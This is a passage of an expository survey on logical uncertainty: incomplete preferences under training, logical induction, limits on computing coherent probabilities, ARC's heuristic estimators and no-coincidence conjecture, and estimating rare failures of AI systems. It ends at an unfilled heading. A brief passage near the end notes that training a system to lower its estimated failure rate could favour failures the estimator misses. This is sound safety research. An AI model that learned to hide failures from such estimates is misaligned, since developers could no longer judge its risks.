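An agent that already follows Petersen's rule would gain nothing from the offer, because it would never have planned to toss a coin in both cases. Petersen argues more generally that no alternative series of actions could predictably make such an agent better off by its own preferences. But the agent avoids the loss by coordinating its choices, much as the commitment would. In this example, any plan that sometimes takes B when lucky and sometimes takes A when unlucky is worse on both scales than some other plan. The agent's preferences can still have gaps when it plans, since it may also decide to take A+ when lucky and A when unlucky, or to take B both times,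 but it cannot toss a separate coin for each pair of unranked options.

In the discussion of Petersen's article, Gillen concluded that if a complete ranking could have produced everything an agent actually does, designers could build an agent with that ranking and would not need gaps. But the two agents may differ in what they would give up to get one option over another. An agent that ranks A+ above B must be willing to give up something small to get A+, while an agent with a gap between them may refuse. Because the gap does not require refusal, a designer who wants the agent to refuse has to add that to the choice rule.

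### Training and the survival of gaps

Petersen's theorems show that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid losses, but not that training will preserve those gaps. People often mistake arguments for one claim for arguments for the other. In the cases the theorems cover, an agent that already has gaps and a good rule for planning has no reason of its own to give up the gaps. But training changes an agent according to how well it scores, whether or not the agent would approve.

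Suppose a developer trains an agent that swaps freely, and penalises it whenever it goes from A+ to A by way of B. At least two changes would stop the penalties. The agent could learn to remember what it has turned down, or learn a complete ranking, for example by adding its two scores. Adding the scores requires no memory of past offers, so training might produce that solution more easily. This is the strongest version of Wentworth and Lorell's argument, because it does not require the agent to be tempted by a contract, or even to understand one.

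The pressure against gaps may also come from single choices. If the reward is always 5 for B and 6 for A+, training teaches the agent to take A+ over B even when it makes only one choice. An agent with a gap between A+ and B would earn less reward whenever it took B. It would lose nothing by its own preferences, but training scores it by reward. Whether gaps survive therefore depends on both what the developer rewards and how well the agent plans.

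There is little direct evidence about what happens in practice. Larger language models choose more decisively, as we would expect if training tended to complete their preferences. But this is weak evidence, because forcing a model to choose can hide gaps in its preferences.

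## Assigning probabilities to unproved claims

Planning ahead protects an agent from losses only if it can work out where its plans lead. A finite agent often can't, so it needs probabilities for claims whose truth is already determined by logic or computation. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives an example from game theory. Two programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate if each finds a proof that the other will. But a program that has not yet found a proof may need to judge how likely the other is to cooperate.

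### What a finite reasoner should achieve

A finite reasoner should assign sensible probabilities to claims it has not yet proved, such as 1 in 10 that an unknown digit of π is a 7. It should revise them as it gets new proofs or thinks for longer, and it should use patterns that it notices but cannot yet prove. Suppose a program, prg, takes and outputs a number, but is too slow for the reasoner to run on the input 7 today. The reasoner can still see that "prg(7) = 0" and "prg(7) = 1" cannot both be true, so its probabilities for the two claims should add up to no more than 1.

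Using patterns to assign probabilities to claims before they are proved is the hard part. A reasoner could give every claim a probability of 0 and raise it to 1 when a proof is found. It would eventually be certain of every theorem, but its probability for each theorem would be useless until then.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) traces the problem back to at least 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good proposed weakening the laws of probability for limited reasoners. The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested a different weakening in 1967. The standard laws require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. Under proposals like Hacking's, this rule applies only once the reasoner has proved the implication. She can therefore be unsure of a theorem, but these proposals don't specify how probable the theorem should be while she only suspects the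 implication.

Hacking also wanted to weaken the Dutch book argument, which holds that a rational person never accepts bets that guarantee a loss. Ellery Eells later explained that the standard version demands too much, because a bookmaker can guarantee a profit just by knowing one logical fact that the other person does not.

Daniel Garber wanted to explain how an old observation can support a new theory. For example, astronomers had long known that Newton's theory could not explain a shift in Mercury's orbit when Einstein showed that general relativity could. Einstein had discovered a logical connection between his theory and the known shift. In 1983 Garber therefore let a reasoner be uncertain whether a theory implies an observation, and treated "A implies B" as a sentence with its own probability. A reasoner who is certain of A and of the implication must also be certain of B. Garber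 did not specify how probable the implication should be before anyone has checked it.

Haim Gaifman worked out in 1964 what fully coherent probabilities for logical sentences would be. He allowed intermediate probabilities for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, but still required certainty about every theorem. He also proposed that a reasoner should approach certainty about a general claim as it sees more and more examples, and eventually all of them. These conditions describe the probabilities a reasoner with unlimited time should end up with, but not how a finite reasoner could reach them. No program can even approach probabilities that are coherent and meet the condition on general claims, so Garrabrant and colleagues dropped that condition.

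### Prices, proofs and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Every sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 0.7, anyone may buy the share from it, or sell the share to it, for 70 cents. The reasoner's aim is to set prices that nobody can exploit indefinitely by an efficient method. The model has the following parts:

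- The deductive process is a program that supplies theorems. Each day it outputs a finite list that includes everything on the previous day's list. For example, the list on day n could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.
- The market is a program that sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence each day.
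- A trader is a strategy that determines how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell each day, given all the prices up to and including that day's. It is efficient if a program can work out its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

A trader's orders must also change continuously with the prices, because some sentences are about the market itself. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. Below that price, a share is worth $1 and a trader should buy it. Otherwise, the share is worthless and a trader should sell it. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would want to trade at every price. If its orders changed continuously, there would be some price in between at which it neither bought nor sold.

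We also need to measure a trader's gains while the truth of many sentences is unknown. A world is any way of marking every sentence as true or false. A world is plausible on day n if it follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and marks everything on that day's list of theorems as true. New theorems make some worlds implausible. In each plausible world, a trader's net worth is its cash, which can be negative, plus $1 for every share it holds in a true sentence, minus $1 for every such share it has sold.

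A trader exploits the market if its net worth in plausible worlds never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. In symbols, the set

{W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day and W is any world plausible on day n}

is bounded below but not above, where Tᵢ is the trade on day i and W(…) is its value in world W. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A computable market that meets this criterion is a logical inductor.

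### Trades that make money

Suppose a claim has a price of 0.7 and its negation has a price of 0.4. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.10. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the trader pays out exactly $1.00 and keeps 10 cents without needing to know which one it is. If the prices stay the same and it repeats the trade every day, it gains $10 in 100 days, and its gains grow without limit.

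A continuous version of this trader sells an amount of each share equal to the sum of the two prices minus 1. At prices of 0.7 and 0.4, it sells a tenth of a share of each and gains 1 cent. Its gain each day is the square of the excess over 1, so it never loses. In a logical inductor, the total of these gains over all days must be finite, so the excess must shrink towards zero. The criterion still allows prices of 0.7 and 0.4 on any particular day.

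Other trades only become profitable when a theorem arrives. In an example from *Logical Induction*, a trader buys 4 shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents and sells 3 shares of its negation at 5 cents. It also sells 1 share of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, at 98 cents. The trades cost it $2.47 in total. Its net worth depends on the world:

| Is "1 + 1 = 2" true? | Is Goldbach's conjecture true? | Net worth |
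|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | $0.53 |
| Yes | No | $1.53 |
| No | Yes | −$6.47 |
| No | No | −$5.47 |

All four rows are plausible until the deductive process proves that 1 + 1 = 2. After that, only the top two remain plausible, so the trader is at least 53 cents ahead whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true.

A trader can even profit from sentences that the axioms don't prove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list of theorems, φ or ψ is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 together.

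*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts valuing shares by plausible worlds with a market that pays out only when a proof appears. Such a market would price a sentence's provability rather than its truth. If neither the sentence nor its negation had a proof, shares in both would be worthless. When shares are valued by plausible worlds, the two prices should add up to 1, because each world makes either the sentence or its negation true.

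### Constructing the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by describing a program that computes one. Each day, the program combines many traders into one, then looks for prices at which the combined trader cannot gain.

The market program first needs a list of efficient traders. No general method can determine whether a given program is efficient, so the market program pairs every trading program with every time limit, such as 5n³ steps on day n, and cancels the day's order whenever the trading program exceeds its limit. Every efficient trader appears on the resulting list. Trader k joins the market on day k, so the market program considers only finitely many traders each day.

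Next, the program caps the traders' losses. Without a cap, one trader's losses could cancel out another's gains. The program therefore runs separate versions of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. If an order could push a version's net loss above its budget in some plausible world, the program scales the order down, to zero if necessary.

It then adds up the orders of all these versions, giving the version of trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^−(k+b). The weights keep the total loss finite. Even if every version lost its whole budget, the combined trader would lose only

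Σ b × 2^−(k+b) = $2,

where the sum runs over all positive whole numbers k and b.

The program can now look for prices. One way to adjust them is to raise the price of each sentence by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. The orders change continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys shares only at $1 and sells them only at $0. Neither trade can make money, so the combined trader cannot gain from the day's orders in any world.

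Suppose, for example, that when a sentence has price p, one trader orders 0.8 − p shares and another orders 0.2 − p, where a negative order means selling. If their weights are 1/2 and 1/4, the combined order is

1/2 × (0.8 − p) + 1/4 × (0.2 − p) = 0.45 − 0.75p,

which is zero at a price of 0.6. After weighting, one trader buys a tenth of a share and the other sells a tenth, so in effect they trade with each other. If the sentence is true, the buyer gains 4 cents and the seller loses 4. A trader that keeps losing uses up its budget, and its orders then have less effect on prices. Prices therefore come to depend more on traders with a record of being right.

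A program may not be able to write down the exact fixed point, so it searches for prices, written as fractions, that keep the combined trader's gain to at most 2^−n dollars on day n, and therefore to at most $1 over all days. If an efficient trader could exploit these prices without ever falling more than $5 below zero after joining, the program would never scale down the version with a $6 budget. The combined trader would then receive a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 in total on the other versions. Its own gains would be unlimited too, which contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

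### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the criterion to meet only two requirements, that a program can compute the probabilities and that no efficient trader can exploit them. They then proved that many other desirable properties follow. They usually prove a property by describing a trader that would exploit any market without it.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one. It would gain at least 20 cents each time, so its total profit would grow without limit.

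The limiting prices are coherent, which means they obey the laws of probability. The limiting price is 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute. If two sentences exclude each other, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying the cheaper side and selling the more expensive one, as with the claim and its negation.

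A price also never converges to 0 without a disproof, or to 1 without a proof. Suppose the price of a sentence that the axioms do not refute fell towards 0. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on one share when the price reached 1/2, 25 cents on another at 1/4, and so on. It would never risk more than its $1, but in some plausible world it would own an unlimited number of shares worth $1 each.

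These properties hold in the limit of an infinite process, but a logical inductor can also give true claims high prices before they are proved. Suppose that the program prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but that the axioms can prove this only for each input separately, by running prg. This takes 1 day for the first input, 10 days for the second, 100 for the third and so on. Let claim n be that prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. The price of claim n on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even though the proof arrives long after day n.

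If the price of the current claim kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof and then buy another. It would gain at least 5 cents each time and never have more than $1 at stake. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's often unproved claims after verifying enough of them. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down, however hard they are to prove.

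Prices also come to reflect logical relationships between claims that are still undecided. For example, exactly one of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" is true, so the sum of their prices on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if nobody can yet predict which is true.

When there is no pattern to find, prices approach the frequency with which similar claims are true. For example, let claim n be that a particular digit of π is 7. The position of that digit must grow much faster than n, because a program can compute the nth digit in a time that grows no faster than a power of n. Suppose that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subset of these claims in which the frequency of true claims differs from 1 in 10. Then the price of claim n on day n approaches 0.1 as n grows. Each claim's price later moves to 0 or 1 as the deductive process settles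 the digit.

A reasoner that assigns good probabilities can still look badly calibrated. Suppose claims come in batches of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit decides whether a whole batch is true. The reasoner should give each new claim a probability of 50%. But after a true batch of a billion claims, nearly all the claims given 50% so far are true, and after a larger false batch nearly all of them are false. *Logical Induction* therefore proves that average probabilities will match the frequency of truth only under certain conditions. One is that the frequency converges. Another is that an efficient program can find out whether each claim was true before the reasoner assigns a probability to the next one.

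Today's price also approaches what the reasoner expects the price to be later. If it expects a claim to cost 90 cents next month, the claim should already cost about 90 cents, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying it now and selling it then. The reasoner can therefore expect to change its mind, but it cannot predict in which direction. It can also price sentences about its own prices. If sentence n is "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents", its price on day n approaches 80 cents, so close that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

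A logical inductor can take on a new assumption ψ in the usual way, by dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ to get the probability of φ given ψ. The resulting prices form a logical inductor for the old axioms plus ψ. Early prices may break the rule that "φ and ψ" can't be more probable than ψ. For example, if "φ and ψ" were priced at 0.12 and ψ at 0.01, the division would give a probability of 12. The definition therefore caps the result at 1.

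### How long the guarantees take

None of these properties guarantees a good price on any particular day. If we set every price of a logical inductor to zero on day 23, it is still a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited amount from one bad day. Similarly, by the theorem about prg, the prices will be close to 1 after some day, but the theorem gives no useful bound on when.

The construction helps explain why learning can be slow. A trader that exploits a useful pattern may be far down the list. Trader 1,000 has a weight below 2^−1,000, so its stake would have to double about 1,000 times before it had as much influence as a trader near the top, and those doublings may not happen quickly.

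Computing the prices is also impractical. Suppose the combined trader wants to trade only 100 sentences and the program considers only prices in whole cents. There are then 101^100 possible lists of prices, more than 10^200. Whole cents might still be too coarse, because the allowed error halves every day. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

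The algorithm also cannot prioritize the claims that matter for a decision, so an agent that must act before a computation finishes needs another method. Its prices come without reasons, unlike estimates built from explicit arguments. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shortened version of the work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

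The existence proof is still important. Philosophers had proposed many conditions for good reasoning without omniscience, and some of them turned out to be impossible to satisfy together. "Logical Induction" proves that a single computable process can satisfy many of them, at least in the long run.

### Why no program can compute coherent probabilities

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, ask how close a computer can get to coherent probabilities for arithmetic. Their question comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wanted a system of inductive logic whose language was rich enough for science and whose probabilities a learning machine could use.

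Mercier and colleagues start with a 1982 system by Gaifman and Marc Snir, which gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1. They prove that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them. Such a formula would also define which sentences of arithmetic are true, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula can do that.

The difficulty comes from a condition that Gaifman introduced in 1964. It requires the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. A reasoner that satisfies this condition and is certain of every theorem of Peano arithmetic must assign probability 1 to every true arithmetical sentence and 0 to every false one.

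This result does not apply to logical inductors, because their limiting prices violate Gaifman's condition. Assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. For each number n, Peano arithmetic can prove that no contradiction has a proof of n symbols or fewer, so the limiting price of each of these claims is 1. But Kurt Gödel proved that it cannot prove the general claim that no contradiction has a proof of any length, so the limiting price of that claim is strictly between 0 and 1.

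Mercier and colleagues then drop Gaifman's condition and keep two others. The reasoner must be certain of every theorem of Peano arithmetic, and if two sentences provably exclude each other, the probability that either is true must be the sum of their probabilities. Some probability assignments that satisfy both conditions are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge on each probability. To construct one, they go through all the sentences in order and accept each one unless it contradicts the axioms together with the sentences already accepted. Accepted sentences get a probability of 1 and the others get 0. Averaging several such assignments gives intermediate probabilities.

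However, no program can compute such probabilities to any desired accuracy. If one could, we could use it to go through all the sentences, choosing at each step either the sentence or its negation so that everything chosen so far had a joint probability above zero. The chosen sentences would form a computable, consistent theory that included Peano arithmetic and proved or disproved every sentence in its language. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out such a theory.

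This second result also applies to logical induction, which Mercier and colleagues do not discuss. The limiting prices of a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic satisfy both of their conditions, so no program can compute those prices to arbitrary accuracy. The prices on any given day are computable because they need not satisfy the conditions exactly, and the market may still underprice some theorems that day.

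The result also explains part of the problem with waiting times. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and margin of error, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of its limit. We could then compute the limiting price by running the market until that day, which the result rules out. So no such program can exist for Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, or for any other computable process whose probabilities converge to coherent ones. Useful bounds on the waiting time could still exist for a restricted class of sentences, such as those with short proofs.

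Mercier and colleagues think probabilities that can be computed only in the limit are useless to finite reasoners, because the reasoner can never tell how close an estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They suggest looking for a computable alternative that does not require the reasoner to know every theorem but lets it infer B once it has learned A and "A implies B", much as Garber required. Logical induction is already a partial answer, since its prices can be computed each day and come to conform to logical relationships before proofs are found. But their objection to long-run guarantees applies to it too. They point out that sensible scientists rely on results about very large samples only when they know that the error shrinks reasonably fast, and logical induction offers no comparable assurance.

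## Estimating quantities from heuristic arguments

A logical inductor's prices come without reasons, but mathematicians often judge an unproved claim by arguing for what the answer should be. At the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* whether a program could weigh such arguments. Such a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, would take a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it, and return a best guess.

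The estimator would start from the presumption of independence. If no argument connects two events A and B, it estimates that

Pr(A and B) ≈ Pr(A) × Pr(B),

and it revises the estimate if a later argument shows a connection.

### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but we can estimate how many lie below one million. By the prime number theorem, about 1 in ln N of the numbers up to N are prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For one million, ln N is about 13.82. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, the expected number of pairs would be

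1,000,000 × (1/13.82)² ≈ 5,240.

But the two events are connected, because both depend on which small primes divide x. If the parities of x and x + 2 were independent, both numbers would be odd with probability 1/4. Since x + 2 is odd whenever x is, the probability is 1/2 and the estimate should double. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Each number has a 2/3 chance of not being a multiple of 3, so if these chances were independent, neither number would be a multiple of 3 with probability 4/9. The actual probability is only 1/3, because x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Other primes need similar corrections.

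| Prime | Chance that it divides neither number, if independent | Actual chance | Correction | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | × 2 | 10,480 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | × 3/4 | 7,860 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | × 15/16 | 7,370 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | × 35/36 | 7,160 |
| All primes together | | | × 1.32 | 6,920 |

There are actually 8,169 pairs. Most of the remaining error comes from using the frequency of primes near one million for smaller numbers, where primes are more common. If we instead add up 1/(ln x)² over every x and apply the same correction of 1.32, we get about 8,250.

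An estimate like this can be wrong by chance or because of an overlooked connection, and its probabilities account only for chance. The uncorrected argument also predicts that below one million there are about 5,240 pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime, and it implies with probability 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. The only one is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime.

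Some connections are much harder to find. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers, the presumption of independence predicts about three solutions with a and b up to a million, and infinitely many overall, but there are none. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and further analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Finding no small solutions therefore rules out large ones too.

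The same kind of argument worked better for Leonhard Euler's 1769 conjecture that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. The argument predicts infinitely many, very sparse solutions, and Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988.

### What an estimator should satisfy

A proof checker need not give an answer until it receives a valid proof, but a heuristic estimator always returns a number. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. With no further information, the estimator should count each digit as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, which gives a total of 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. Once the estimator has a proof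 for every digit, it returns the correct sum, 78.

The 2022 paper lists several properties that an estimator should have, besides returning constants correctly:

- Linearity: the estimate of aX + bY equals a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Respect for proofs: once the estimator has a proof that a quantity is at least zero, its estimate stays at least zero, whatever other arguments it receives.
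- Stability: irrelevant, repeated or reordered arguments do not change the estimate.
- Presumption of independence: if no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

Even simple rules can violate linearity. Suppose an estimator returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with nothing else known about them. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so their sum is 1. But the estimator returns 1/2 for each, so its estimates add up to 2.

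Christiano, Neyman and Xu did not require every argument to improve the estimate. In the digit example, the first proof is correct but moves the estimate from 90 to 90.5, further from the true sum of 78.

They knew of no estimator with all the properties they wanted. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, studied the problem for circuits made of logic gates. For these circuits, a method based on linear programming can satisfy linearity and respect for proofs, but uninformative arguments can change its estimates.

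### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

The 2024 paper adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Like a logical inductor in the long run, it should not expect to revise its estimate in any particular direction. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a subset of Π. The principle then suggests a condition called iterated estimation:

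G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

For example, before the estimator receives the proof about the first digit, it should expect its next estimate to be 90, although that estimate turns out to be 90.5. A related condition, error orthogonality, requires the estimator's error to be uncorrelated with its estimates of other quantities from the same arguments or fewer.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues propose these conditions but do not construct an estimator that satisfies them along with the earlier ones. A program might satisfy iterated estimation trivially by detecting questions about its own estimates and treating them as a special case. The conditions are also hard to use when designing an estimator because even the simplest cases involve the estimator's own code.

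They therefore tried requiring errors to average to zero over many similar problems and to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors. They proved that such estimates can be very hard to compute. For one simple problem, the expected product of several normally distributed variables, finding an accurate linear combination of two estimates is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula.

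The requirement can also conflict with sensible ways of combining arguments. Suppose we want to count the ways to give three workers three different jobs. Worker 1 can do every job, worker 2 can do jobs 1 and 2, and worker 3 can do only job 1, so there is only one way. Consider three estimates:

- If the workers choose suitable jobs separately, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 combinations. Three random choices avoid a clash with probability 6/27, which gives 6 × 6/27 = 4/3.
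- If we start from the jobs and choose a suitable worker for each, we also get 4/3.
- If we use only the fact that 6 of the 9 worker–job pairs are suitable, we get 6 × (6/9)³ = 16/9.

A natural way to combine the estimates from workers and jobs is to multiply them, then divide by the overall estimate to avoid counting the shared information twice. This gives (4/3 × 4/3) ÷ 16/9 = 1, which happens to be correct. But the rule does not meet the accuracy requirement. A regression that meets it over tables of random numbers can return a negative number of ways when only one worker–job pair is suitable. Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy over a set of problems was the wrong requirement, and they had no formal version of their principle that they found satisfactory.

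### The no-coincidence principle

A heuristic estimator can get a surprising quantity right only if there is an argument that explains it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed in 2023 that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, there should be an explanation, even if nobody could prove it. The principle does not cover every small coincidence. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, notes that 10 bits can specify roughly 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, we should expect about 10 to occur by chance.

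The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. Take a circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of none would be about e^−1,024, or 1 in 10^445. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has none, for the obvious reason that it turns the ten final zeros into ones.

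According to the conjecture, some fast program can check explanations of this property for circuits of any size. The program accepts every circuit that has the property when given a suitable short piece of advice, but it rejects 99 per cent of random circuits whatever advice it is given.

An earlier version concerned circuits that always output 1, but a checker could handle those by running them on a few random inputs, without needing an explanation. The centre would revise the current version too if someone found a similar trick.

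The informal principle is hard to refute, since a missing explanation may be one that nobody has found yet. To refute the formal conjecture, someone would have to show that no fast checker works. If the checker had to reject every circuit without the property, instead of only 99 per cent of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every logical formula with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists doubt that NP = coNP, but nobody has disproved it. The actual conjecture is weaker, so refuting it would also disprove NP = coNP, and we shouldn't expect that soon.

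The centre thinks a proof is also unlikely, because even if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably cannot rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. Hilton says the centre would have to abandon the conjecture if the property turned out to be common among random circuits, since having the property would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. A refutation that exposed more than a flaw in the wording might lead the centre to doubt that neural networks can be explained and to change its research direction.

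### Arguments and track records

Suppose a program takes 20 bits and returns 0 or 1, and it returns 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Someone who extrapolates from these outputs will estimate its average output at close to 1. The Alignment Research Center's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* contrasts this with what it calls a mechanistic estimate. If the only available argument suggests an average of 0, the mechanistic estimate becomes 100/2^20, or about 0.0001. This estimate includes the 100 known outputs but does not use them to predict the others.

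If the program always returns 1, the track record is a far better guide until someone finds an argument that explains the pattern. Random sampling also has the advantage that overlooked connections can't distort its estimates. But it requires cases that resemble the ones we care about, and enough of them to include rare events. A logical inductor requires even more, because it gives weight to arguments like the one about twin primes only after many of them have led to accurate predictions.

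A heuristic estimator could use a good argument the first time it appeared, but someone has to find the argument. The estimator can also go wrong if the arguments are incomplete or selected to mislead. For instance, an argument might give the values of all the positive terms of a long sum and none of the negative ones. The two methods also depend on each other, since part of our reason for trusting the presumption of independence is that it has often worked.

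### Tests on neural networks

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proposed random neural networks as another setting for the conjecture. A neural network passes numbers through layers of units, each of which applies an activation function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that very wide networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs.

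The most detailed comparison with sampling so far concerns a similar kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) takes networks with random weights and estimates each network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running any inputs through it.

They used cumulant propagation, which the 2022 paper had introduced and judged inadequate as a general estimator. This method describes the values in each layer by statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution. The method calculates how each layer changes these statistics and ignores cumulants above a chosen order.

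In the first layer, for example, the total reaching a typical unit is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance close to 2, given the weights Wu and colleagues used. Their usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with 0, so the unit's average output can be calculated without sampling as √2/√(2π), or about 0.56. In later layers, the totals are not exactly normal, so the higher-order cumulants matter too.

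Wu and colleagues compared their estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples. For networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than random sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the error was about 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed depth and sufficiently small error, the method needs less computation than sampling once the network is wide enough. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

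This is good evidence that analysing a network can beat sampling, but only for fairly shallow networks with random weights. The comparison counts operations, not running time, and minor operations currently take up most of the method's running time. In a small experiment that trained a network with 8 units per layer to imitate one with 16, training on the method's estimates worked slightly worse than ordinary training on samples.

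### Estimating rare failures

Sampling is least reliable for rare events. Suppose an AI system handles a billion requests a day and does something catastrophic once in ten million requests. It will cause about 100 catastrophes a day, but a test on a million random requests has a 90 per cent chance of finding none. A good estimate of the failure rate could show developers the danger before they release the system, or let them train it to reduce a risk they have never observed.

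Wu and colleagues tested their method on rare events by estimating how often an output of a four-layer random network would exceed a threshold. They gave the method about as much computation as it takes to run 5,695 random samples. For probabilities around 1 in 570,000, its typical error was under 30 per cent of the true value. With the same budget, sampling's typical error would have been about 1,000 per cent, because it would usually find no cases and occasionally find one. The method did better than every alternative they tried until probabilities fell to about 1 in 50 million.

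*Competing with sampling* shows how many samples an argument about structure could save. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18. But if one overlooked cause produces all three conditions once in ten million requests, the true probability is at least 10^−7, a hundred billion times higher than the estimate. Wrongly presuming independence could make a dangerous system look extremely safe.

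This matters even more if developers train a system to lower its estimated failure rate, because training could favour failures that the estimate misses. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants estimators that remain reliable under such training. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that a finished network's structure might be too well hidden for any practical analysis to recover. ARC therefore hopes to record the structure as it forms during training and give it to the estimator as advice.

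No such method exists yet for trained networks like those in current AI systems. Their weights are far from random, and their inputs come from people rather than a known distribution. Researchers also need a reliable way to recognise a catastrophic output. *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that the centre does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate, and it calls continued failure on simple cases "a huge red flag".

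## Choosing actions before the computation is finished

An agent that has a probability for an unproved claim can act on it at once or calculate further. Suppose a bet costs $3 and pays $10 if two distant binary digits of π are both 1. An agent that cannot predict the digits gives this claim a probability of 0.25, so the bet has an expected value of

(0.25 × 10) − 3 = −0.5,

and the agent should decline it. If the agent could work out the digits first, it would bet only if the claim were true. It would then have a 25 per cent chance of gaining $7 and no chance of a loss, so its expected gain would be

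0.25 × 7 = 1.75.

The agent should therefore pay up to $1.75 for the calculation. A logically omniscient agent would value it at nothing.

### When to stop calculating

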